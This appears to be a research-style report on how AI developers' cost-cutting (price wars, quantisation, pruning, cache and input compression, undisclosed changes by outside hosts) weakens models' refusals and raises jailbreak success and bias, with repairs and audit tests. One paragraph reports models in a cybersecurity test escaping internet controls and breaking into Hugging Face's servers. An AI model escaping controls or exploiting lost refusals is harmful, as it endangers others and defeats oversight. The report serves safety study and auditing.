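# Safety-relevant capability losses when AI developers cut costs

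## Why developers choose cheaper or more general systems

An AI developer trains a model once and then runs it, perhaps billions of times, to answer people's requests. Running a trained model, called inference, costs money every time. Developers, and the firms that build products on their models, therefore keep looking for ways to answer the same request with less computing. They can store the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantisation), which saves memory. They can lower the reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model reasons before it answers or acts. They can use a smaller model, either by making it the default, as OpenAI has done for ChatGPT's free users, or through a router, software that decides which of several models answers a request. They can also replace a system that does one job with a model that does many.

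Most of these measures replace a more capable system with a cheaper one. The last replaces a specialised system, one designed, trained or restricted for a single task or field, with a general-purpose model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and adds that people frequently adapt them to particular domains. The distinction is therefore unclear in practice. A medical chatbot, for example, may be a general-purpose model with a page of added instructions.

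Either trade can weaken safety-relevant capabilities in ways the developer's bill does not show. A safety-relevant capability is something a system must do reliably to avoid harm, such as refusing a dangerous request, resisting instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, or giving correct medical advice. A capability loss is a measured fall in such a capability after a change of model, version or setting. Measuring it means counting failures before and after the change, for instance by comparing refusal rates (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines). Users often feel that a model has got worse, and they are sometimes right, but the feeling is not evidence without such a count.

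### The price war of 2026

Developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text, and usually set one price per million tokens of input and a higher one per million tokens of output. Early in 2026, many companies urged employees to use as many tokens as they could. This led to high bills because some developers, including Anthropic, had switched from flat subscriptions to charging by use. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI compete for more cost-efficient AI models*, one chief executive showed the head of a Paris startup a one-month bill for millions of dollars.

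Cheaper alternatives were easy to find. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek offer open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can host or alter them. Semafor reported that Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some customers saved up to 95 percent by using expensive models only for complex tasks. By mid-August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described customers from Silicon Valley to Europe moving work to cheaper models.

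OpenAI made its largest cut on 30 July 2026, when it lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80 percent. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that the cut came three weeks after launch, when such cuts often take months. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributed the cut to efficiency. Rewritten low-level code had helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and further experiments had made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If those two gains simply stack, they account for a cut of only about 30 percent. Other improvements that OpenAI mentioned without figures may explain the rest, and so may a thinner profit margin. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, noticed that at its old price Luna would have done worse than a DeepSeek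 model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. He doubts that anyone makes a cut of that size without outside pressure.

The table shows some of the price changes in Woolf's timeline, in dollars per million tokens (input / output). For a new model, the earlier price is its predecessor's.

| Date (2026) | Model | Earlier price | New price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
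| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (for three months) | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

Costs have fallen further for some customers than list prices suggest. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. It rereads the whole earlier conversation at every step, and developers charge a lower rate for text their servers have cached. Woolf estimates that these cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of what a coding agent consumes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reported that Anthropic lowered its cache rate for Opus 5.5 by 60 percent. This cut helps explain why a model with a 20 percent lower list price can cost 40 percent less to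 run on typical work, by Anthropic's estimate.

In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. Ten days later, on 22 September, the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* linked the timing to investors who want returns, low-cost Chinese rivals, and Anthropic's approaching stock-market listing. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) indicates the scale of the money behind that pressure, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of more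 than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years.

The companies' new releases did not straightforwardly contradict their call for a slowdown. That call concerned the frontier, and Nolan (2026) observes in *What AI slowdown?* that the new models were no major step up in capability. But Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5 matched its flagship, Fable 5.1, on most work, and it charged $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5, compared with $10 for Fable 5.1. A release like that does not advance the frontier, but it gives many more people access to a model close to it.

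The September models suggest that a cheaper model is not necessarily less safe. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and better resistance than Opus 5 to planted instructions. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cheaper pair did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts in the company's alignment tests, including tests for misleading claims about coding work. Both sets of results come from the companies that sell the models, and Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The available evidence still points towards improvement, but it compares each model with its predecessor, so it doesn't cover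 customers who save money by moving from a flagship to a small model.

The price cuts did slow customers' spending for a while. Ramp, which tracks corporate spending, saw token spending rise by 42 percent in July but only 1.5 percent in August and September, even as usage kept growing. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that Ramp's economist attributes the slowdown to price competition, budget limits and the redirecting of requests to cheaper models. The pressure to economise is uneven. The heaviest 1 percent of companies spent nearly $10,000 per employee over the summer, while the median company spends $12 to $15 per employee a month and has little reason to cut back. The price war continued after September. Higgins's *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming* reports that OpenAI undercut Anthropic again in November with GPT-6.2, in the week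 of Anthropic's listing.

### What a general model saves, and what it costs per use

A firm that wants a specialised system for one field has to collect the data, train the model, write the tests, pay experts in the field to check the answers, and repeat much of this work whenever the field or the software changes. The developer of a general model pays for training, testing and upkeep once and spreads the expense over its uses in every field.

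An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a company wants AI in 20 fields. Building, testing and maintaining a specialised system for each field costs $2 million a year, or $40 million in total, while one general model that covers all the fields costs $10 million. The general model is bigger, so each of its answers costs 1 cent, compared with 0.2 cents for a specialised system. The general model therefore saves $30 million a year in fixed costs but costs 0.8 cents more per answer, so it is cheaper overall unless the company needs more than 3.75 billion answers a year. The general model's advantage is even greater for a small customer that rents it by the token, because the developer spreads the fixed costs over all its customers.

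The saving from testing is less certain. A developer can run one set of safety tests on a general model and count it towards all 20 fields, but mistakes specific to medicine or law will mostly show up in tests that doctors or lawyers helped to write. Commissioning those tests reduces the saving, and a developer that skips them doesn't know whether its model makes those mistakes.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They argue that the main energy burden of AI has moved from training, which happens once, to inference, which is continuous, and that models that reason at length increase the computation per query by orders of magnitude. They propose many small models, each trained on carefully chosen material from one domain and on explicit structures such as knowledge graphs (networks of facts and the relations between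 them). A small general model would route each question to the specialists it needs, and only those would run. They say this would cut the energy used per query by orders of magnitude and let an organisation replace one specialist without retraining the rest. They acknowledge that the usual approach of training one giant model on text from the open web has practical advantages, since the data are available in bulk and take no extra effort.

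Their paper proposes how the industry might develop, and it measures savings in energy more than in money. The price war also limits how much money specialised models can save. At list price, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 0.7 cents on GPT-6 Sol and 0.035 cents on GPT-6 Luna. A specialised system that cost nothing to run would therefore save $7,000 per million answers against Sol but only $350 against Luna, which would not pay for a team of specialists. So the cost argument for small specialised models is strongest where volumes are enormous or the only adequate general model is expensive. Elsewhere, the case for them has to rest on greater accuracy, or on their running on a phone or inside a hospital's own network.

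### The incentive as an inequality

Suppose a developer can switch to a cheaper or more general system that fails slightly more often. Let *s* be the saving per use, *Δp* the extra probability that a use ends in a harmful failure, *H* the cost of the harm when it does, and *b* the share of that harm which the developer itself bears. The switch pays for the developer if

*s* > *Δp* × *H* × *b*

and it pays for society as a whole only if

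*s* > *Δp* × *H*.

The two conditions differ only in *b*. If the developer bore all the harm it caused, they would coincide.

In a hypothetical case, switching to a cheaper system saves a developer $0.01 per use but causes one extra failure in every 100,000 uses, and each failure does $5,000 of harm. The expected harm is $0.05 per use, five times the saving. A developer that bears 10 percent of that harm loses $0.005 per use, half the saving, so it switches. Over a million uses, the developer saves $10,000 and ten more people are harmed. The harm totals $50,000, of which others bear $45,000.

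With this saving and this harm, society loses from any switch that adds more than one failure per 500,000 uses, but the developer gains until the switch adds one per 50,000. Between those rates, a developer acting sensibly in its own interest leaves society worse off. Failure rates this low are also very hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, and comparing two systems that both fail occasionally takes more. A developer can therefore make a harmful switch in good faith because its tests were too small to find the extra failures.

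Falling prices affect the inequality in two ways. First, customers care about how many dollars they save by switching to a weaker model, and that saving can shrink when all models get cheaper. Moving a task from GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna saved $4 per million input tokens before the price cut of 30 July and $4.80 after it. Moving from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6 Luna saves only $1.90, so a customer has less to gain by accepting the weaker model. Second, lower prices increase use. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports a finding by Citadel Securities that cheaper tokens are raising total spending on AI, an example of the Jevons paradox. If use grows tenfold and the failure rate stays the same, the number of people harmed also grows tenfold.

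The developer's side of the inequality leaves out reputation, liability and lost customers, which all raise what a failure costs the developer. In the example, the switch stops being worthwhile for the developer if these push its share of the harm above 20 percent. How much they add depends on whether anyone connects the harm with the switch. A bank that loses money when its coding agent deletes a database will know whom to blame, but a person who gets slightly worse medical advice may never find out, and so will neither sue nor cancel a subscription. Society's side leaves out a benefit, since a cheaper system may reach people who could not afford the better one and would otherwise have had nothing. But a price cut that comes out of the developer's margin only moves money from seller to buyer, so it cannot offset extra harm to society.

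The inequality also treats each developer in isolation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on precautions. In equilibrium, more enmity between the teams raises the risk of disaster, and when skill matters very little compared with risk-taking, no team takes any precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams lower it, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team becomes less likely to win. Information also increases the risk, which is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The model fits price competition only loosely, because a price war has no end point and developers that lose customers can return with a better offer. But the same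 mechanism, in which each team cuts precautions in response to the others, requires only that rivals can gain customers by cutting costs.

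## What compression does to a model's safety behaviour

A developer that wants a cheaper system can compress a model it already has instead of building a new one. Compression may take only ten minutes and can cut the memory the model needs by three quarters. In terms of the inequality above, it offers a large saving per use, and the question is how many extra failures come with it. Developers have long checked whether a compressed model still answers questions well. More recently, researchers have begun to measure how often it still refuses requests that the original refused, and their results differ, in one case for the same model.

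### How compression works

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. Quantisation uses fewer bits. Four bits allow only sixteen values, and if these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.133 apart. Quantisation then rounds a weight of 0.30 to 0.333, the nearest value. No weight in this range changes by more than 0.067, but nearly all of the model's billions of weights change slightly.

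A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. Real files shrink somewhat less, because quantisation software divides the weights into small groups, stores a separate scale for each group, and often leaves parts of the model at 16 bits. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) measured Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 14.96 GB before 4-bit quantisation and 5.40 GB after it (apparently in binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger than decimal ones).

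Each group of weights has its own scale because one large weight can make rounding less accurate for all the weights that share its scale. Suppose one weight in a group is 1 and all the others lie between −0.05 and 0.05. With sixteen evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, every small weight rounds to either −0.067 or 0.067, and most of the differences between them disappear. Two popular 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample text through the model and use the results to choose better rounded values. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on laptops, has its own formats, ranging from 8 bits down to 2.

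Pruning removes weights from a model, usually by zeroing the ones that contribute least. This can save less memory and time than one would expect. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model took up as much memory as before, and it ran much faster only when the zeros followed a regular pattern that the graphics chip could take advantage of.

Distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The distilled models in the same comparison were the fastest or nearly the fastest, but von Rad and colleagues estimate that training them took 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster, compared with 10 to 17 minutes for quantising.

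The other two methods do not change the model's weights. One is to quantise the KV cache. As a model processes a conversation, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation this cache can take more memory than anything else, and the software that runs the model can quantise it during the conversation. The other method, input compression, uses an additional model, an encoder, to turn a long text into a small number of vectors, which the main model reads in place of the text.

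### Losses that quality checks miss

The usual check on a compressed model is perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Other checks compare the model's answers with reference answers. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a developer can skip the safety tests when a model scores well on this second kind of check.

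The experiment tested six open-weight models of up to about 7 billion parameters and 45 quantised versions of them. All went through the same tests of text quality and safety, and the safety tests included harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). In nine quantised versions, quality fell by no more than 2 points or rose, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A tenth version narrowly missed these thresholds. The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its main quality score rose by 8. Seven of the nine were among the eleven versions that used AWQ or GPTQ. Across all 45 versions, each quality measure moved in the same direction as each safety measure in some models and in the opposite direction in others, so no single rule could convert a quality score into a safety score.

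In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found that perplexity can also miss the loss of refusals when only the cache is compressed. They ran 1,894 prompts through eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits and quantising only the keys and values. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8 percent. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3 percent, but a perplexity check would have caught this failure, because the model's perplexity had already risen more than a thousandfold at 6 bits. Google's Gemma 2 9B held up through 3 bits, then lost 91.8 percent of its refusals at 2 bits.

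These were mostly simulations, in which the researchers rounded the numbers and immediately expanded them again. They also tried vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models, with the cache in 8-bit floating-point formats. The loss of refusals evidently varies a great deal between 8-bit formats. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 30.3 percent of its refusals in one floating-point format and 7.1 percent in a more precise one. It had lost 0.2 percent in the simulation of 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels.

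UNICOMP, the broadest comparison, covers seven compression techniques and more than 40 datasets. It scores each compressed model's safety relative to the original's. The score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and the ability to recognise when a request that sounds dangerous is harmless. The table shows the results for the two main models, with 100 meaning no change.

| Technique | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
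| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit weights, AWQ | 98 | 93 |
| 4-bit weights, GPTQ | 84 | 87 |
| 8-bit weights and activations, SmoothQuant | 102 | 96 |
| Half the weights removed, Wanda | 101 | 77 |
| Half the weights removed, SparseGPT | 101 | 78 |
| Distilled to roughly half the size | 84 and 86 | 72 |

Across 17 combinations of model and technique, there was essentially no correlation (−0.04) between how much ability a model kept and how much safety it kept. Truthfulness did follow ability closely. Distillation did badly on safety in both models, but three distilled models are too few to say much about distillation in general. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), an older comparison of three models and five techniques, concluded that quantisation preserves trustworthiness better than pruning. The results in the table support that conclusion for Qwen but contradict it for Llama.

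Compression can also make a model more likely to give stereotyped answers. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions, races and so on. The text never contains the answer, so the right response is always that one cannot tell. They asked each question five times at each of five precisions, then looked at the questions on which the 16-bit model had never picked the stereotyped answer. At 3 bits, Qwen 2.5 7B picked it at least once on 6.0 percent of those questions, Mistral-7B on 17.7 percent and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on 21.1 percent. At 8 bits the figure was below 1 percent for all three, so chance variation between runs accounts for little of the rise.

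Rath and Maliakkal also say that standard measures miss the change, but their results support this less clearly than their summary suggests. They write in their summary that perplexity rose by less than 3 percent at 4 bits for all three models, but their results show rises of 2.8 percent for Mistral, 4.0 percent for Qwen and 10.5 percent for Phi. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 10 to 83 percent, which is too much to overlook. The claim holds best for Mistral at 4 bits, where 5.6 percent of the questions had changed.

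The largest consistent losses came from input compression. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) compared how often four models refused harmful requests given as ordinary text and as vectors from an encoder.

| Model | Refusal rate, plain text | Refusal rate, compressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 9.0% |
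| Llama 2 7B | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Refusal rates also fell on two public sets of harmful requests. But Nguyen and Lin designed the experiment as a stress test and compressed the entire request. Products that use such encoders normally compress only a long document and leave the user's question as text, which can still trigger the model's safeguards. Their judge recorded only whether the model refused, so some of the new answers may have been useless to someone trying to cause harm.

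### Compressed models that refuse more

Other researchers have found the opposite. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) combined 225 malicious tasks with ten jailbreak prompts and found that Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, another open chat model, refused more often after light pruning. Mistral's model barely changed, and heavy pruning reduced refusals. *Compressed but Compromised?* reports a similar pattern. Removing 10 to 30 percent of the weights, or quantising to as low as 4 bits, made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while stronger compression made them less resistant.

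*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) is the largest of these tests, covering nine models, three precisions and about 322,000 answers. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards at the start. Attacks on it succeeded 18.5 percent of the time at 16 bits and 36.0 percent at 4. Prasad and Pal see a bigger risk in sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, because at high temperatures a vulnerable model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

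A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, though. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. But the 4-bit version's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style was also 5.7 percentage points higher. The model had become more likely to refuse prompts written in that style without getting better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless requests, so it is weaker evidence than the jailbreak result.

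Some of the apparent safety of pruned models may come from lost capability. In UNICOMP, Qwen kept 77 percent of its safety score when Wanda removed half its weights freely, but 89 percent when the removed weights had to follow the regular pattern, which damaged its reasoning far more. One possible explanation is that a model that can no longer work out a multi-step answer can't give much harmful help either, but von Rad and colleagues did not test this.

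### Why the studies disagree

The compression method explains some of the disagreement. In Kadadekar's experiment, AWQ and GPTQ caused most of the damage. Q4_K_M, a common llama.cpp format of slightly under 5 bits, never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 3 points when a language model judged the answers. Kaya tested Q4_K_M on two models and found no significant change in either. But Prasad and Pal used AWQ for their 4-bit versions and mostly found no harm.

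Two of the studies found conflicting results for Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ version's refusal rate fell by 23 points. In Kaya's study, the AWQ version complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original model, and the GPTQ version complied less often. Kaya built the versions with different software from Kadadekar's, and Kadadekar tested plainly harmful requests instead of jailbreaks.

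No single model family was consistently the most fragile. Qwen 2.5 7B, which appears in several of these studies, lost nine tenths of its refusals with a 4-bit cache but kept 93 percent of its safety score with 4-bit AWQ weights, and it was the steadiest of the three models in the bias study. Larger size seems to help a little. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that larger models were steadier under quantisation and that the small Phi-3.5-mini was the least steady, with a refusal loss of 10 percent at 4 bits and 8 percent at 8 bits. Xu and colleagues found that a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model kept its refusals at 4 bits while the 7-billion-parameter one did not, but their 72-billion-parameter Qwen still lost 98 percent of its refusals at 2 bits.

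The measured loss of refusals can depend heavily on how researchers count them. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" takes little computing, but it misses refusals worded differently and can count an answer that apologises and then complies. For one version of Mistral-7B in Kadadekar's experiment, the keyword count and the judging model's count differed by 65 points. The damage also looks smaller by the judging model's count. By that count, the largest change in any 3-bit version was 8 points, although one of those versions is on the list of dangerous ones for a loss of 14. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses are large by both counts, at 57 and 51 points by the judging model's. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers as a second judge, all ten versions stayed on the list.

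The measured effect of compression also depends on which behaviour is tested. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that models at low precision still refused openly harmful requests but showed more bias in their free-form writing. Two accurate studies of the same quantised model could therefore report opposite results if one tested refusals and the other tested bias.

Some measures also count changes in only one direction. Xu and colleagues count refusals that became compliance but not the reverse, so a model would appear to lose refusals even if equal numbers of borderline answers changed in each direction. In one test by Kaya, an 8-bit version, which predicts text almost exactly as well as the original, changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but about as many changed in each direction and the overall rate hardly moved. Kaya therefore reports only the net change and compares it with the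 net change at 8 bits.

Kaya then tested whether the changes at 4 bits came from quantisation in particular or whether any disturbance of that size would have caused them. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance had dropped, while Qwen 2.5 3B had given harmful answers to 24.2 percent of requests, up from 18.0 percent, in a test that made refusals easier to bypass. (Based on human labels, the increase was 19 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33.) Kaya used the rounding errors from the 4-bit versions to make further versions of each model. Six had errors of the same size in a random pattern, which changed the results by up to 7 points in either direction but by close to zero on average. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the estimated change, and errors of half or double the size gave roughly proportional changes.

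So the direction of the change depended on the particular rounding errors, and neither the number of bits nor the model predicted it. The best available explanation for the disagreement is that different software rounds the same model differently, which makes each version slightly more or less likely to refuse. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about another. These findings come from a single author, who tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and was the only human to label answers.

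It also can't explain the losses of 55 to 68 points that Kadadekar found in Llama 3.2 1B and Microsoft's Phi-2, which are far beyond anything Kaya's random versions produced. A quality score that rises by 8 points after quantisation is suspicious too, since rounding has no obvious way to improve a model. Those versions may have started to answer in a completely different way. If so, a check for change in either direction would have flagged them, while a check for decline did not.

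### Close decisions and shared scales

Several papers explain these losses by how close the model's decisions are. Let *m* be the margin by which a model favours refusing over complying, and let rounding add random noise of typical size *σ* to that margin. The probability that the decision flips is then

*P*(flip) = Φ(−*m*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bit that the developer removes roughly doubles the distance between levels and therefore doubles *σ*. The table applies this to two invented refusals, a close one with a margin of 2*σ* at 4 bits and a clear one with a margin of 6*σ*.

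| Precision | Close refusal flips | Clear refusal flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits | 2.3% | about 1 in a billion |
| 3 bits | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 bits | 31% | 7% |

*QuantiBias* uses this argument to explain its result. Training directly teaches models to refuse openly harmful requests, so those decisions have wide margins, but open-ended writing has no comparable protection. The argument would also explain why the model with the weakest safeguards suffered most in Prasad and Pal's test. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that quantised agents made nearly the same mistakes as the originals, but more often. The two error patterns had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18 percent of the failures were of a new kind.

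That last result doesn't fit well with Rath and Maliakkal's claim that the stereotyped answers in their quantised models are genuinely new behaviour. Five tries per question are too few to establish this, because a model that picks the stereotype one time in twenty will not pick it in any of five tries 77 percent of the time. Many of the "new" biases may therefore have been rare ones that became common.

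Random noise can flip at most half of the decisions between two options, because enough noise makes each choice random. Qwen lost 90 percent of its refusals with a 4-bit cache and Gemma lost 92 percent with a 2-bit cache, so the compression must have either pushed the models systematically towards compliance or broken them.

Xu and colleagues argue that compressing the cache makes models lose refusals because channels share a scale. A few channels (single positions in the key and value vectors) have far larger values than the rest. If all channels in a layer share one scale, the large ones determine it, and the small ones are rounded to a few levels, like the small weights in the earlier example. Refusals that depend on the small channels can then be lost, while perplexity hardly changes because it averages over everything the model does. To test this, the researchers gave every channel in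 each model's most sensitive layer its own scale, which reduced the number of lost refusals by 50 to 100 percent. They also describe a second type of model, in which refusals depend on the large channels and separate scales should help little. None of their eleven models is a clear example, since separate scales reduced lost refusals by at least 50 percent in all of them.

Another explanation involves the refusal direction, a direction in a chat model's internal activations. Earlier research found that whether the model refuses depends largely on how far its activations move along this direction. Nguyen and Lin found that this movement was strong when the model received a harmful request as text but collapsed when it received the request in compressed form. They attribute the collapse to the encoder's training, which rewards it only for preserving the content of a text. The encoder can lose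 whatever in the original wording triggers a refusal without making the content harder to reconstruct.

The same idea has less support for quantised weights. Kadadekar found the refusal direction almost intact in every quantised version examined, including those that had stopped refusing. Kaya found that the 4-bit versions moved along that direction as expected, but so did versions whose behaviour had not changed. Developers can't yet tell from a quantised model's internals whether its safety behaviour has deteriorated.

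### What the repairs recover

The best-documented repairs are for the KV cache. Xu and colleagues first find the layers that refusals depend on, then choose a repair for each model based on the result. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on one GPU. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they kept the first two of 28 layers at 16 bits and quantised the others to 4, which reduced the share of lost refusals from 90.3 to 1.9 percent. For Gemma 2 at 2 bits, using a separate scale for every 64 channels was enough on its own to reduce losses from 91.8 to 2.7 percent. The same treatment only halved Mistral-7B's losses, from 15.2 to 7.3 percent.

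These repairs reduce the memory saving. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen needs 7 percent more memory, but that figure is the share of layers they left uncompressed. Each of those layers takes four times the space, so the cache should grow by about 21 percent, which would still leave it at less than a third of its original size. Phi-3.5-mini loses more of the saving because the repair leaves 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits. By the same arithmetic, its repaired cache is only 43 percent smaller than the original, compared with 81 percent smaller under 3-bit quantisation alone.

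Developers can similarly find the weights that matter most for refusals and keep them at higher precision. They can also realign a model while quantising it, so that the rounding preserves both refusals and text prediction. Kadadekar discusses such methods without testing them, and notes that anyone who uses them must check the result with safety tests, since quality scores would not reveal a failed repair.

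Another group of repairs works on the refusal direction. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes artificially inducing this direction in a compressed model and claims no statistically significant downsides. Nguyen and Lin add a similar signal to the encoder's vectors when these appear to contain something harmful. They report that refusals return to nearly their original rate and that answers to harmless requests do not get worse. Their method works only with encoders that produce a fixed number of vectors.

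Better sample text helps ability more than safety. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 55 percent on a set of school maths problems if the sample was mathematical problems, and 37 percent if it was general web text. They saw no significant gain for quantised models and did not report one for refusals.

The simplest remedy is to compress less. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions had a significantly different refusal rate from the original, and 8 bits still halve the memory. A developer who needs 4 bits can at least reduce testing by using Kadadekar's quick screen, which checks how the opening words of a model's refusals change after quantisation. Of 45 quantised versions, the screen flagged all ten dangerous ones for full safety tests and cleared 23. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same 45, so how well it works on other versions is unknown.

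### From small models to frontier ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest model tested has 72 billion. Kadadekar warns against applying the results even to models with 13 billion. Bigger models might do better, because they generally tolerate compression well and a developer with strong safety training may give its refusals wider margins. Prasad and Pal's results support this. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen shows that size doesn't remove the problem if the compression is severe enough. Most of these experiments also used single English requests, whereas customers of frontier models use most of their tokens in long agent sessions.

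Outside researchers can't test how quantisation affects a closed model's safety behaviour, because they don't have its weights. The published safety results for such a model are therefore informative only if the developer ran the system card's tests at the precision it serves to customers. If it did, the results already include any damage from compression. If the developer tests at 16 bits and serves at 8 or 4, or changes the precision after release to save money, the published refusal rates were measured on a model that customers aren't using. With open-weight models, this mismatch can arise without the developer's knowledge, since an outside host may quantise the model and not disclose it.

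## Outside hosts that serve an altered model

Few customers run a large open-weight model themselves. Most rent access from a host, a firm that runs the model on its own servers, and send requests to an endpoint, the host's web address for that model. Many hosts offer the same model. In the summer of 2024, for example, nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, sold access to Meta's Llama models. Their customers saw the answers but not the weights or software that produced them.

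A host can therefore quantise the model or answer some requests with a smaller one, and keep the savings, with little risk that a customer will trace a bad answer to the change. Customers also can't infer from a normal price that the host serves the unaltered model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts' list prices for popular models are within 5 percent of the official price, while speed varies far more.

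### Comparing two sets of answers

Models choose their words partly at random, so one odd answer doesn't prove that a host has altered the model. Answers can differ even with the randomness turned off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned it off for 100 requests and never got exactly the same output from a host as from their own copy of the model, probably because different chips and software round numbers differently. An auditor therefore has to collect many answers from both the host and a reference copy, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

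*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for whether a host is serving an altered model. The auditor sends 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages, to both the host and a reference copy that runs the developer's published weights, and asks for 50-token continuations. Each answers every prompt about ten times, for a total of 250 answers each.

The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let *S* be the average count. The distance between host and reference is

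*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(host, host) − 2 × *S*(reference, host).

If the host runs the same model, the three averages differ only by chance, and *D* is close to zero. If instead two reference answers share 9 tokens on average, two host answers also share 9, and a reference answer and a host answer share only 7, then *D* is 4. Statisticians call this kind of distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

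To judge whether 4 is large, the auditor shuffles all 500 answers together, deals them into two random piles of 250 and computes *D* again. After a thousand shuffles, the auditor knows how large *D* gets when the labels mean nothing. If the real *D* is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the host fails at the 5 percent level, which an honest host will also do one time in twenty. (In most of their simulations, Gao and colleagues drew fresh answers from the reference model instead of shuffling, and found the same trends either way.)

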